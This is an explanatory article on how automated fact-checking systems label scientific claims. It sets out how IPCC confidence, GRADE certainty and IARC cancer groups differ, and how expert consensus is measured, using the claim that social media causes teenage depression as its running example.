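# How automated fact-checkers should represent contested expert consensus and scientific uncertainty

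## What automated fact-checkers do, and what a true or false verdict leaves out

Automated fact-checking uses software to judge whether a claim holds up against evidence. Journalists at organisations such as PolitiFact do this by hand, and one claim can take them hours or even days because they have to find sources, decide how far to rely on each and compare them. In 2014 the computer scientists Vlachos and Riedel proposed splitting the job into a sequence of smaller tasks that language-processing software could attempt one at a time, and most systems still work this way. *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, 2021) describes four tasks: choosing a claim, retrieving evidence, predicting a verdict and writing a justification.

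The design suits claims with a settled answer, such as how many manufacturing jobs a country gained under one president, but it is less suited to scientific claims. In *Using machine learning to verify scientific claims*, an essay for the OECD, Wang points out that scientific claims are not clearly true or false, because each result gives only limited evidence and contradictory results are common. For example, researchers have spent years studying the claim "social media use causes depression in teenagers", and Australia has already restricted social media for under-16s, but none of the usual verdicts describes the findings.

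### From claim to justification

Some systems choose claims whose truth the public would want to know, such as "Over six million Americans had COVID-19 in January" rather than "water is wet". Guo and colleagues note that this standard is subjective and changes with the news. Other systems choose only claims that someone could check with available evidence, which rules out "cubist art is beautiful". The depression claim passes both tests, but neither identifies it as contested.

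Automated fact-checkers now use large language models at every later step. *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares models using a simple version of the whole process. The model first splits a complex claim into sub-claims. For the depression claim, these might be that heavier users are more depressed, that the use comes before the depression, and that the use causes the depression. The system then searches Google for the original claim and keeps the title and snippet of the top result. The model condenses these into a short statement of evidence. Finally, it reads the claim, the sub-claims and its summary, and writes a justification and a verdict.

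The last step receives only a summary of the search result. If the summary drops the words "in a cross-sectional survey", nothing later in the chain can restore them. Guo and colleagues also find that most systems treat the source they search, whether an encyclopedia or a search engine, as trustworthy. A "true" verdict therefore means that the claim agrees with what the search returned.

Automated fact-checkers differ in when they write the justification for a verdict. *Automated Justification Production for Claim Veracity in Fact Checking* (2024) distinguishes systems that write it before the verdict, after it, together with it, or in a separate process. The order matters because a justification can be readable and convincing without reflecting how the model reached its verdict. Writing the justification afterwards keeps it consistent with the verdict, but the system then has to justify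 a label that is already fixed. Some recent systems write a full article. *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (2026), an entry in a shared exercise for fact-checking systems, ties the article to the verdict, so a verdict that is too coarse could affect several paragraphs.

### The three usual verdicts

Most systems label a claim as supported, refuted or not enough information. These labels come from *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018), a dataset built from Wikipedia. Annotators wrote 185,445 short claims by extracting and altering facts from Wikipedia pages, then labelled each one against Wikipedia's text. Their instructions were to consider only the sentences they had selected, and to judge whether those sentences alone gave strong reason to believe the claim or stronger reason to disbelieve it. They chose "not enough info" when no amount of information in Wikipedia could settle whether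 the claim was true.

The resulting verdict describes only how a claim relates to some sentences and does not establish whether the claim is true. In one of the examples, a page describes Shakira as a Colombian singer. Most people would take that to refute "Shakira is Canadian", but Thorne and colleagues advised annotators to answer "not enough info", because a person can hold two citizenships and the sentence does not rule out that she does. Guo and colleagues prefer "supported" and "refuted" to "true" and "false" for the same reason, since many systems never assess the evidence itself.

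Researchers who built scientific datasets mostly kept the three labels, but the third, "not enough information", has two meanings. Vladika and Matthes (2023), in *Scientific Fact-Checking*, found that in one dataset it means that none of the candidate abstracts contains suitable evidence. In others it means that the evidence itself indicates that nobody yet knows whether the claim is true. A reader who sees only the label cannot tell which meaning applies.

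Consensus verification checks a claim against the whole literature, so each label covers more situations. Ai, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?*, distinguish this task from checking a claim against one given document. They use "refute" both for claims that the evidence contradicts and for claims that a thorough search finds no support for. They use "uncertain" when the evidence is ambiguous, incomplete or in conflict, and count it as an abstention. They justify the broad use of "refute" by placing the burden of proof on the claim, and say that the label concerns whether the evidence warrants acceptance, not whether the claim is false. That is reasonable for curators deciding whether a protein interaction belongs in a database, but a member of the public will probably read "refuted" as "false".

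A true or false verdict leaves out three different situations. A claim is disputed when substantial evidence or informed experts point in opposite directions. Evidence is insufficient when too little relevant evidence exists or the search found too little. The system abstains when its confidence in its output is too low to give a verdict, which can happen even on a claim that science settled long ago.

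### Why neither true nor false fits the example

The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology commissioned 14 scholars to review the evidence on the depression claim and related claims. Their report, *Understanding the impact of smartphones and social media on children* (2026), draws on seven earlier reviews. Adolescents who spend more time on social media report poorer mental health, and the correlation is small but consistent. This could be because social media harms mental health, because poor mental health drives young people to social media, or because something else, such as family circumstances or genes, affects both. Studies that follow the same people over time give some evidence that heavier use comes before a decline in mental health, but the pattern varies in strength between studies and doesn't appear in all of them.

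A verdict of "supported" would present this correlation as a cause. Wright (2022), in *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language*, argues that true and false do not fully capture changes like this from the original finding, which are common when journalists report science, and proposes measuring how the information changes between two texts about the same finding. A verdict of "refuted" would treat experiments that nobody has run as experiments that found no effect. "Not enough information" is the closest fit, but it groups a claim that has a repeatedly observed correlation and some evidence about timing with claims that nobody has studied.

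### How claims resist a verdict

Some claims are ambiguously worded. *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (2026) gives the example "Silver nanoparticles provide superior antibacterial coatings for medical implants", on which annotators disagreed because it doesn't say what the coatings are superior to. The depression claim has several ambiguities. "Depression" could mean a diagnosis or a high score on a questionnaire, and "teenagers" could mean the average teenager or some of them. "Use" could mean hours a day or what someone does in those hours. *One social media habit linked to anxiety and depression in teens* (Laws, 2026) reports on a Norwegian study of more than 4,000 adolescents that separated five behaviours and found that comparing oneself with others was the strongest predictor of symptoms. Even "causes" is unclear if the effect runs both ways. *Scientists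 expected social media to link to teen depression and anxiety alike* (Dolan, 2026) describes a five-year American study that suggests it does for addiction-like use and depressive symptoms. Thorne and colleagues excluded vague claims from their data, but a public fact-checker cannot do that.

A claim may also be untested. The DSIT report found no reviews of how time spent with AI chat applications affects adolescents' mental health. It also found no experiment that had asked healthy adolescents to cut down on social media and then measured the result. A central question can therefore remain untested even in a heavily studied topic, and a system that counts papers would miss this.

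Even when studies exist, they may be too weak to support the claim. *The association between orthorexia nervosa and social media use* pools data on 10,868 people and finds a small positive correlation between social media use and an unhealthy fixation on healthy eating. It rates the certainty of that evidence "very low" on a scale that many medical reviewers use. Every study measured people at only one point in time, and the results varied a good deal between studies, problems that more participants would not have fixed.

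Studies can also conflict. *Reducing Social Media Use Decreases Depression Symptoms*, a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many studies) of randomised trials, found what its title states. But Dolan (2026) reported in *Does limiting Instagram and TikTok actually improve mental health?* that, in four experiments with more than 870 young adults, telling people to keep to 30 or 60 minutes a day did not improve their mental health. Most of them broke the limit, so the experiments tested the instruction more than the reduction, and the conflict may be smaller than the headlines suggest.

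Two long-running studies are harder to reconcile. *The Effects of Social Media on Adolescent Mental Health* followed 1,195 young people in Melbourne. Those who used social media for more than two hours a day had about six more cases of high depressive symptoms per 100 a year later than those who used it for under an hour. A Swedish study followed more than 3,000 young people for five years. Pedro (2026) reports in *Social media and young people's mental health* that time on social media did not predict their later mental health after the researchers adjusted for differences present at the start.

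Experts can accept the same results and still disagree. Several meta-analyses put the correlation between time on social media and depression between 0.11 and 0.17. Squaring those figures shows that about 1 to 3 per cent of the variation in symptoms goes with time spent. Another analysis found that the likelihood of depressive symptoms rises by 13 per cent with each extra daily hour. The link sounds negligible when stated as a share of variation and alarming when stated as a rise in likelihood. The psychologist Christopher Ferguson (2026), in *A New Study Finds Reducing Social Media Time Doesn't Improve Mental Health*, reads the literature as showing that time on social media predicts "basically zero" once other factors are controlled for. After Babel's *The Case Against Social Media*, from a newsletter associated with the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, argues that social media is harmful and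 counts the observations of parents, teachers and clinicians as one of its seven lines of evidence. Part of the disagreement is therefore about what counts as evidence and how large an effect has to be before it matters.

Some of what looks like scientific disagreement is about values. According to After Babel's *New Study Finds Most Experts Share Concerns About the Effects of Smartphones*, whether the evidence is "enough" depends on who is deciding and what standard of proof they choose. A criminal court requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, while a parent deciding whether to buy a phone may act on much less. The two could agree on every study and still disagree about whether the evidence is enough, and another experiment would not settle that disagreement.

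Expert opinion also changes over time. Ai and colleagues took some of their test claims from a database of signals between cells, whose curators had accepted certain entries in 2020 but rejected them by 2025. Opinion on whether social media harms teenagers has changed in a less orderly way. In December 2025, *This is your teen's brain on phones and social media* (2025), in The Philadelphia Inquirer, described researchers as beginning to agree that there was harm. Eleven months later, in *Does time on social media make teens anxious and depressed?*, Cotton and Gleeson (2026) said they were surprised to find only a very weak link across 37 studies. Fact-checkers working in those two months could reach different verdicts even if both read the evidence available to them correctly.

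### Five quantities behind one verdict

If a fact-checker displays "supported, 80%", the number might mean any of three different things: the chance that the claim is true, the share of experts who accept it, or the chance that the software picked the right label.

| Quantity | Definition | Question for the depression claim |
|---|---|---|
| Claim probability | How likely the claim is to be true, given the evidence | How likely is it that social media use causes depression in teenagers? |
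| Evidence certainty | How good the body of evidence is, and so how far anyone can rely on its estimate | How much would good new experiments be likely to change the picture? |
| Expert agreement | How the relevant experts' judgements of the claim are distributed, not only what most of them think | How many experts see harm, benefit, no effect or "it depends"? |
| System confidence | The probability the system gives that its own output is correct | How sure is the software that "insufficient evidence" is the right label? |
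| Reader trust | How far a reader believes and relies on the verdict | Will a worried parent accept that label and act on it? |

Claim probability and evidence certainty are the easiest to confuse. Suppose a precisely worded version of the depression claim is given a probability of 60 per cent. If that figure rests on surveys taken at a single point in time, one good experiment could move it to 30 or 90. If it rests on a dozen large trials with mixed results, one more trial would hardly change it. The second estimate is far more reliable, even though the probability is the same.

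Experts can largely accept a claim while agreeing that the evidence for it is weak. Capraro, Globig and colleagues surveyed more than 120 researchers over several rounds for *A consensus statement on potential negative impacts of smartphone and social media*. Most of the panel believed that heavy use of smartphones and social media can cause behavioural addiction, but 92.2 per cent agreed that the evidence for this is only correlational. "Experts agree" would be an accurate summary of either finding, but it would mislead readers if it did not say what the experts agree on.

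None of the 26 claims put to the panel was about depression. The closest item was an opening question about the overall effect of smartphones and social media on adolescents' mental health. Of the experts, 26 per cent answered that the effect was negative, 4 per cent that it was positive, and 66.7 per cent that it depends on the context. A system that reported only the first two figures would suggest that a large majority of the experts saw the effect as negative, and would omit the answer that two thirds of them gave.

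System confidence is the software's confidence in the label it assigns. A system could be 95 per cent confident that "insufficient evidence" is the right label for the depression claim, even though the claim's own probability is unknown. It could also be 95 per cent confident in "supported" because it had found one abstract that strongly favoured the claim. These figures are informative only if the system is well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence closely matches how often it is right.

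Reader trust can be high or low regardless of the other four. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey cited by After Babel, 44 per cent of parents named social media as the most negative influence on teenagers' mental health. That figure measures parents' existing beliefs, not their reactions to fact-checks, but a parent in that group may well read "insufficient evidence" as an evasion, even when the label is correct and the system has good reason to be sure of it.

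## How scientific bodies grade the certainty of a finding

A fact-checker can use an existing scale to report the certainty of evidence separately from its verdict. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, grades the certainty of thousands of statements in its reports. Medical reviewers use GRADE, which the orthorexia study used to rate its evidence "very low". The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, sorts chemicals, foods and occupations by the strength of the evidence that they can cause cancer. The three scales use similar words for different quantities.

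### How the IPCC arrives at a confidence level

IPCC authors make two judgements about each key finding, following the *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010). They rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, according to its type, amount, quality and consistency, and they rate agreement as low, medium or high. *Background material* (Skea, Pichs Madruga and colleagues, 2026), a briefing for an IPCC workshop, describes this as agreement in the literature, so the rating is not a poll of experts.

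The authors then combine the two ratings into a confidence level, which runs from very low to very high. Confidence rises with both evidence and agreement, but no formula sets the level, and two teams may give the same combination different levels. If evidence is limited and agreement is low, the authors report those two ratings without a confidence level. In every case, they must describe the evidence and agreement behind the finding in a "traceable account" in the chapter.

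An author team using this method would probably split the depression claim in two. It might rate the correlation between use and symptoms, which few researchers dispute, as "medium evidence, high agreement". It might then rate the claim that use causes the symptoms as "limited evidence, low agreement" and add nothing further.

Authors can also state an overwhelming finding as plain fact, with no grade. In 2021, the IPCC called it "unequivocal" that human influence has warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land. But Mastrandrea and colleagues tell authors to report low-confidence findings only in areas of major concern. *CLIMATEX* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2023) tests whether language models can reproduce the IPCC's grades, using 8,094 statements collected by searching the reports for sentences that ended with a confidence label. It leaves out "very low confidence" because the final reports contain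 almost no such statements, and the search could not pick up findings stated as plain fact. A system that learns only from labelled sentences will therefore miss many of the weakest findings and some of the strongest.

### Why "low confidence" does not mean "unlikely"

The IPCC expresses probability on a separate scale, which it calls likelihood.

| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
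| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The ranges overlap, so a very likely finding is also likely. A system that stored "likely" as 83 per cent, the middle of its range, would add precision that the authors did not give. Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer authors to give a narrower range or a full probability distribution where they can. They also rule out using "about as likely as not" to mean that nobody knows.

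Confidence describes how well supported a finding is, while likelihood is the chance of an outcome. Rolling a six with a fair die is unlikely, at about 17 per cent, but anyone can be very confident of that figure. The IPCC said in 2021 that it had low confidence in long-term trends in how often tropical cyclones occur, because older records are too poor to show them. This does not make a trend unlikely, so a fact-checker should not treat "low confidence" as "refuted".

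Authors should normally give a finding a likelihood only if they have high or very high confidence in it, and they can then omit the confidence level. A system that finds "very likely" without a confidence level can therefore assume that the authors considered the evidence good.

The IPCC has not replaced the 2010 note. Skea and colleagues still rely on it and say a review of the panel's procedures is due.

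### How GRADE rates medical evidence

Cochrane, an international network that publishes systematic reviews of medical research, uses a system called GRADE to rate the certainty of the evidence in its reviews. *Completing 'Summary of findings' tables and grading the certainty of the evidence* (Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues, 2024) describes four levels: high, moderate, low and very low. "High" means that reviewers are very confident that the true effect lies close to the estimate, and "very low" means that they have very little confidence in the estimate. Reviewers rate each outcome separately, so the certainty of the evidence on one treatment can be high for one outcome and low for another.

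The starting level depends on the type of study. Randomised trials, which assign people to treatments by chance, start at high, while observational studies start at low because people who choose a treatment often differ in other ways from people who don't. The guides differ on trials that assign treatments without randomising. *Core GRADE 4* (2025), part of a simplified version of the method, starts all non-randomised studies of treatments at low, whereas *Assessing certainty of evidence*, from Australia's medical research council (NHMRC), starts non-randomised trials at high.

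Reviewers then look for five kinds of problem and can lower the certainty rating by one or two levels for each. The first four examples below come from reviews that Schünemann and colleagues use as illustrations, and the last comes from *Core GRADE 4*.

| Reason to lower the rating | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | The way researchers ran the studies could have distorted the results | Many children dropped out of trials of probiotics |
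| Inconsistency | The studies disagree and nobody can explain why | Five trials gave very different estimates of how much probiotics shorten diarrhoea |
| Indirectness | The studies measured something other than what the question is about | Trials of flight stockings measured swelling on a scale that nobody had validated |
| Imprecision | The range of plausible effects is too wide | The stockings might have prevented inflamed surface veins or slightly increased them |
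| Publication bias | Studies with unwelcome results may be missing | All the studies are small and industry paid for them |

Reviewers can also raise a rating, though they rarely do. The GRADE Working Group's *GRADE Handbook* gives three reasons that can justify this: the effect is very large, it grows with the dose, or the likely biases would have made it look smaller than it is. The lowest rating is very low, and one serious problem is enough to lower observational evidence to that level.

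One of the Cochrane examples concerns whether probiotics prevent diarrhoea in children taking antibiotics. For children under five, the evidence comes from seven trials with 1,474 participants. About 22.3 per cent of the children developed diarrhoea without probiotics, compared with 8.9 per cent with them. The rating starts at high, and the reviewers lower it one level for risk of bias because researchers lost track of many children in the trials. They don't lower it for imprecision because every value in the plausible range, 10.1 to 15.8 fewer cases per 100 children, is a clear benefit. The final rating is moderate, and the reviewers write that probiotics "probably" decrease diarrhoea.

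Four trials with 624 participants covered older children, and diarrhoea occurred in 11.2 per cent of those who did not take probiotics and 9 per cent of those who did. The reviewers again take off one level because data on some children are missing. They take off a second because the plausible effect ranges from 5.3 fewer cases per 100 children to 2.4 more, which means probiotics could increase the risk. The rating is therefore low, and the wording changes to "may decrease". A system that checked the claim "probiotics prevent diarrhoea in children on antibiotics" would have to keep both ratings and the age group each applies to.

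A rating also depends on which claim the reviewers are rating. The GRADE Working Group's *What is GRADE?* defines certainty as how certain reviewers are that the true effect lies on one side of a threshold or within a range. The trials in younger children make it fairly certain that probiotics prevent some diarrhoea. If a health service would pay for probiotics only if they prevented at least 13 cases per 100, the reviewers could take off another level for imprecision, because the plausible range includes values on both sides of 13. The same trials would then correctly have one rating for the claim that probiotics prevent some diarrhoea and a lower one for the claim that they prevent at least 13 cases per 100.

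Certainty is also separate from the size of an effect. In the flight stocking trials, stockings reduced swelling by almost five points on a ten-point scale, but the certainty of this finding was rated low because the scale was unvalidated and the people measuring the swelling knew who had worn the stockings. The stockings also reduced symptomless blood clots from about 10 per 1,000 low-risk passengers to 1 per 1,000. That is a small change for any one passenger, but its certainty was rated high.

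### How much medical evidence reaches the top level

Howick and colleagues (2022), in *Most healthcare interventions tested in Cochrane Reviews are not effective according to high quality evidence*, examined 1,567 treatments from a random sample of Cochrane reviews. Each treatment had been compared with a placebo or no treatment. For 87 treatments (5.6 per cent), high-certainty evidence showed a benefit on the review's first-listed main outcome. The reviews measured harms for only 37 per cent of the treatments.

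For most of the other 94 per cent of treatments, the evidence was not good enough to be sure whether they work. The 5.6 per cent leaves out treatments that good trials had shown to be useless, so the share with high-certainty evidence of any kind is larger. Researchers also rarely run placebo trials of treatments that obviously work, such as insulin for type 1 diabetes.

A fact-checker that required high certainty before returning "supported" would almost never give that verdict to a claim about a medical treatment. It would do better to report the certainty along with the verdict, as Cochrane's reviewers do when they write "probably decreases".

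### What IARC's cancer groups measure

IARC assesses whether something can cause cancer in humans. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) collected 1,053 classifications that IARC had made since 1971 and tested language models on them. The paper lists five groups, but IARC dropped Group 4, "probably not carcinogenic", when it revised its rules in 2019, leaving four.

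| Group | Meaning | Evidence that usually leads to it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carcinogenic to humans | Sufficient evidence from studies of people |
| 2A | Probably carcinogenic | At least two of the following: limited evidence in people, sufficient evidence in animals, strong evidence of a biological mechanism |
| 2B | Possibly carcinogenic | One of those three |
| 3 | Not classifiable | Evidence too weak for any other group |

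The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) groups hazards by the strength of the evidence that they can cause cancer. A hazard is something that can cause harm under some circumstances, while risk is the chance of harm at the exposures people actually have. Tobacco smoking and processed meat are both in Group 1 because IARC judged the evidence sufficient for both. But when it classified processed meat in 2015, it cited estimates of about 34,000 cancer deaths a year worldwide from diets high in processed meat and about a million from tobacco. An automated fact-checker that used the group as a measure of risk would wrongly rate the two as equally dangerous.

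IARC attaches no percentages to the words "probably" and "possibly." In 2023 it placed the sweetener aspartame in Group 2B, "possibly carcinogenic," while a separate United Nations expert committee kept its recommended daily limit unchanged. The two decisions are compatible because the committee considered the amounts people consume, which IARC's classification does not. Group 3 doesn't mean that a substance is safe, and a fact-checker should usually treat it as meaning that the evidence is insufficient.

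### Criticisms of the scales

IPCC authors have never used the scales uniformly. In the fourth assessment (2007), one of the three working groups reported only evidence and agreement, and the other two interpreted the numerical scales differently. The 2010 note was partly a response to this, and the IPCC's *Comparison of AR4 and AR5 Approaches* (2017) explains how it also answered six recommendations from an outside review. The note did not end the inconsistency. *Confident, likely, or both?* (Janzwood, 2020) reports criticism that IPCC authors applied it inconsistently in the fifth assessment and that the differences between its scales were still unclear. *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports* (Kause, Bruine De Bruin and colleagues), a survey of IPCC authors, found that physical scientists knew the note better than other experts and followed it more often.

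Two papers propose leaving IPCC authors less to decide when they grade confidence in a finding. In *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation*, Miersch, Lamb, Mastrandrea and colleagues say that confidence statements often rest on expert judgement that others could not replicate. They want authors who assess climate policies to base their confidence on systematic reviews. *Adapting the GRADE approach to guide the evidence assessment in IPCC reports* suggests using GRADE's steps for the same purpose. Both proposals would make a grade easier to trace, but they depend on existing reviews of the evidence, which many climate policies lack.

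More detailed rules don't remove judgement either. Hultcrantz, Schünemann and colleagues acknowledge in *GRADE Certainty Ratings* that some of GRADE's earlier guidance on choosing thresholds confused users. *Misusing I2 for inconsistency, overlooking OIS for imprecision* (2026) gives an example from malaria research in which the trials had too few participants if the drug was expected to cut risk by 25 per cent, but enough if the expected cut was 30 per cent. That assumption could change the certainty rating by a whole level. The paper recommends that reviewers say how serious each problem is, so that readers can tell a rating near the top of "low" from one near the bottom.

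Readers also misunderstand the terms. *Medium confusion*, a 2014 commentary from Future Earth, describes readers assigning widely different numbers to the IPCC's terms. Mastrandrea and colleagues themselves cite evidence that people interpret a likelihood term differently when the outcome is more serious. Printing the percentage range beside the term would help, but GRADE and IARC don't assign percentages to their terms. Their use of "probably" is especially confusing, because it means moderate certainty about an effect in a Cochrane review and Group 2A in an IARC classification.

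A single grade can conceal disagreement. "Medium confidence" could come from limited evidence on which researchers agree, which is close to insufficient evidence, or from robust evidence on which they disagree, which is close to a dispute. The traceable account behind the grade should show which applies, but a fact-checker that reads only the summary will miss this distinction.

The experts who assign the grade may disagree too. *Carcinogenicity of consumption of red and processed meat* (Bouvard et al., 2015) reports that a majority of IARC's working group found the human evidence on processed meat sufficient. The label "Group 1" does not show that there was a minority. Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest that IPCC authors write down their own judgements before discussing them, which should stop a group from agreeing too quickly, but they do not ask authors to publish those judgements. *Uncertainty*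 (2022), a chapter in a book about the IPCC, observes that the panel generally does not assess the uncertainty that its own process creates.

### What a machine can use, and what it cannot convert

Skea and colleagues argue that AI cannot assign IPCC confidence or likelihood ratings, because IPCC authors also draw on their understanding of mechanisms and on unpublished knowledge. Software that works only from papers lacks that unpublished knowledge, but it can still estimate what grade the published evidence deserves. A fact-checker that shows such an estimate should label it as its own, since readers will otherwise assume that the IPCC or Cochrane made it.

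Copying an existing grade is safer, as long as the system also copies what the grade refers to.

| Grade | What it measures | What to store with it | What it does not give |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC confidence | Evidence certainty and agreement in the literature, combined | The separate ratings for evidence and agreement | Claim probability |
| IPCC likelihood | The probability of an outcome | The full range and any stated confidence level | The number of experts who agree |
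| GRADE certainty | Evidence certainty for one outcome | The population, estimate, threshold and reasons for lowering the rating | Expert agreement |
| IARC group | Strength of evidence that something can cause cancer | The type of cancer and the kinds of evidence | The size of the risk |

GRADE's reasons for lowering a rating are especially useful because they show what would improve the evidence. For example, a larger trial can fix imprecision but not the problem of having measured the wrong outcome. The system should also store the date and the version of the rules, because the rules change. The GRADE Working Group expects its *GRADE Book* to replace the *GRADE Handbook* completely by the end of 2026, and a database that still lists IARC's Group 4 is already out of date.

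No table can convert one body's grades into another's. In 2019 a group called NutriRECS used GRADE to assess the evidence on red and processed meat, rated its certainty as low, and suggested that adults could keep eating as much as they already did. In 2015 IARC had put processed meat in Group 1, largely on the basis of the same kind of observational studies. GRADE starts such studies at low certainty, while IARC can accept them as sufficient evidence if they are consistent and if chance, bias and other causes are unlikely explanations. NutriRECS also asked how much people would gain from eating less meat, while IARC asked whether processed meat can cause cancer. A fact-checking system that treated Group 1 as "high certainty" would report that the two bodies disagree about the facts, when much of the difference comes from their questions and standards of evidence.

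## How agreement among experts is measured

Grades of evidence do not show how many experts hold each view, so a fact-checker has to find that out elsewhere. Researchers have counted papers, surveyed thousands of scientists, questioned fixed panels and drafted joint statements, and some now use language models to read a field's literature. They call most of the results "consensus", although the percentages may refer to either papers or people.

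### Counting papers

The well-known figure of 97 per cent agreement on climate change comes from a count of papers. Volunteers working with Cook and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the scientific literature*, rated 11,944 abstracts by whether they endorsed the view that humans are causing global warming. About 66.4 per cent took no position, 32.6 per cent endorsed the view, 0.7 per cent rejected it and 0.3 per cent were uncertain. With the abstracts that took no position excluded, the share endorsing the view was 97.1 per cent.

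Lynas, Houlton and Perry (2021), in *Greater than 99% consensus on human caused climate change*, repeated the exercise on papers published since 2012. Of the 2,718 relevant abstracts in their random sample, only 845 (31 per cent) endorsed the view that humans are causing climate change, explicitly or by implication. Four were sceptical, and the rest took no position. Agreement is 99.53 per cent if the abstracts with no position are left out, as Cook and colleagues did, and 99.85 per cent if they are counted as agreeing.

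Lynas and colleagues prefer to count silence as acceptance, because people who study the effects of climate change rarely restate its cause, just as geologists rarely restate that continents move. Cook and colleagues found some evidence for this when they asked authors to rate their own papers. Authors rated more than half of the papers with neutral abstracts as endorsing the consensus, though only 14 per cent of those asked replied.

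The rule works much less well for a claim still in dispute, because researchers who use it would be assuming the consensus they meant to measure. For example, a paper that measures how many hours teenagers spend online, and takes no view on harm, would count as accepting whichever position the researchers had named as prevailing.

A count also depends on the search terms and the exact claim. Lynas and colleagues would have missed most of their sceptical papers if they had used the 2013 search phrases. Only 19 of their 2,718 abstracts said explicitly that humans are the main cause of recent warming, and most endorsements were of the looser claim that humans contribute to it. The evidence for the stronger claim is also strong, but a fact-checker should cite the IPCC's assessment for it, not this percentage. Counting papers also gives a laboratory that publishes ten papers ten times the weight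 of one that publishes a single paper.

### Surveying thousands of scientists

Researchers can survey experts to find out whether they currently agree with an exact claim. *Development of a novel methodology for ascertaining scientific opinion* describes a June 2023 survey in which Vickers, Adamo and colleagues invited 20,085 scientists at 30 institutions in 12 countries to respond on a five-point scale to a single statement, that science has put it "beyond reasonable doubt" that a virus causes COVID-19. The invitation usually came from someone at the scientist's own institution, and answering took about ten seconds. The team chose a settled question to learn what a consensus looks like on this scale before trying controversial ones.

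They received 6,807 responses, a rate of 33.9 per cent. Durham University's *Professor Peter Vickers uncovers new method to measure global scientific consensus* (2024) calls this the highest ever for a large global survey of scientists. But two thirds of the scientists did not reply, so if 90 per cent of respondents to such a survey agreed with a statement, the share among everyone invited could be anywhere from 31 to 97 per cent. The extremes are unlikely, but on a divisive topic the people who reply may well differ from those who don't.

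Wording can also ruin a survey. Coda Story reports that Vickers first tried a question about the colour of grass, expecting everyone to agree, but it set off an argument about whether objects have colours at all. The COVID-19 statement has a subtler problem, because respondents must judge the strength of proof as well as the cause. If researchers worded the depression claim the same way, someone who thinks it probably true and someone who thinks it false could both answer "disagree".

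The network behind the survey, now called C-SCOPE, has provisional agreement from more than 80 institutions for 2024–27. Repeated surveys would show how opinion changes over time.

### Standing panels that state their confidence

The Clark Center at the University of Chicago's business school regularly asks fixed panels of prominent economists whether they agree with statements about economic policy. Each economist chooses an answer from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", rates their confidence from 1 to 10 and can add a comment. The center publishes the answers by name, along with two totals, one of which gives more weight to confident answers.

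Weighting experts' answers by confidence can reverse the result. Suppose two economists agree with a statement at confidence 3 and a third disagrees at confidence 9. The plain count is 67 per cent in favour, but the weighted figure is 6 out of 15, or 40 per cent. Weighting helps if the third economist is the only specialist on the question, but makes the result worse if that economist is simply bolder than the others, and we can't tell which is true from the stated confidence alone. The panels are also small, and the American one consists of senior professors at elite universities.

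Experts' named comments can show the reasons for their answers, which a total leaves out. The World Wellbeing Panel asked its members about social media and adolescents, and the philosopher Anna Alexandrova and the economist Arthur Grimes both chose "neither agree nor disagree". Grimes thought the evidence of a causal link was very weak. Alexandrova also thought the evidence was poor, but added that values were influencing the experts' judgements more than facts were. A fact-checker that stored only the two neutral answers would lose Alexandrova's criticism of the survey itself.

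### Consensus statements and what their percentages refer to

For the panel on smartphones and social media mentioned earlier, Capraro and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts answer in rounds and the organisers revise the text between rounds. They took 26 claims from Jonathan Haidt's book *The Anxious Generation*. In the first round, experts judged each claim probably true or probably false, or said they didn't know. A review team then wrote a statement about the evidence for each claim, and the experts rated its accuracy over up to three more rounds. The final rating is the share of experts who called the statement accurate or somewhat accurate, excluding those who answered "I don't know".

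| Claim put to the experts | What the final statement concludes | Rated accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Adolescent mental health has declined in the US | There is evidence of a decline | 99.2% |
| The decline among US girls began in the early 2010s | There is evidence on various measures | 96.7% |
| US girls declined more than boys | There is evidence on certain measures | 97.5% |
| Mental health declined in other English-speaking countries | There is evidence for some countries | 99.0% |
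| It declined in Nordic countries | There is some evidence for some countries | 97.9% |
| It declined in Western Europe | There is some evidence, with variation | 97.1% |
| Childhood has shifted from play to phones | Some evidence of more screen time and less time with friends | 95.0% |
| Heavy use can cause sleep deprivation | It can cause some sleep problems; deprivation is unclear | 97.6% |
| Chronic sleep deprivation can harm mental health | There is evidence that it can | 100% |
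| Heavy use can fragment attention | Evidence cannot confirm a causal link | 97.4% |
| Fragmented attention can harm mental health | Evidence is preliminary | 97.2% |
| Heavy use can cause behavioural addiction | Evidence is preliminary and correlational | 92.2% |
| Behavioural addiction can harm mental health | They are associated; the direction is unclear | 96.5% |
| Heavy use can cause social deprivation | Strength and direction probably depend on other factors | 96.7% |
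| Chronic social deprivation can harm mental health | The evidence supports this | 99.2% |
| Girls use visual platforms more than boys | True of some platforms, but not others | 99.1% |
| Social media increases visual comparison among girls | Use is linked to body dissatisfaction; the role of comparison is unsettled | 96.5% |
| It increases perfectionism among girls | It may be associated with it | 96.9% |
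| It increases relational aggression among girls | Evidence is preliminary | 93.9% |
| It exposes girls to others' mental disorders | It may contribute | 96.4% |
| It increases sexual predation and harassment of girls | It may contribute in some cases | 94.0% |
| A third of US college students wish the platforms didn't exist | Evidence is mixed | 94.2% |
| Most US parents want to delay smartphones | There is considerable uncertainty | 94.1% |
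| Waiting until high school for smartphones would help | Evidence is insufficient | 95.4% |
| A minimum age of 16 for social media would help | Evidence is insufficient either way | 93.7% |
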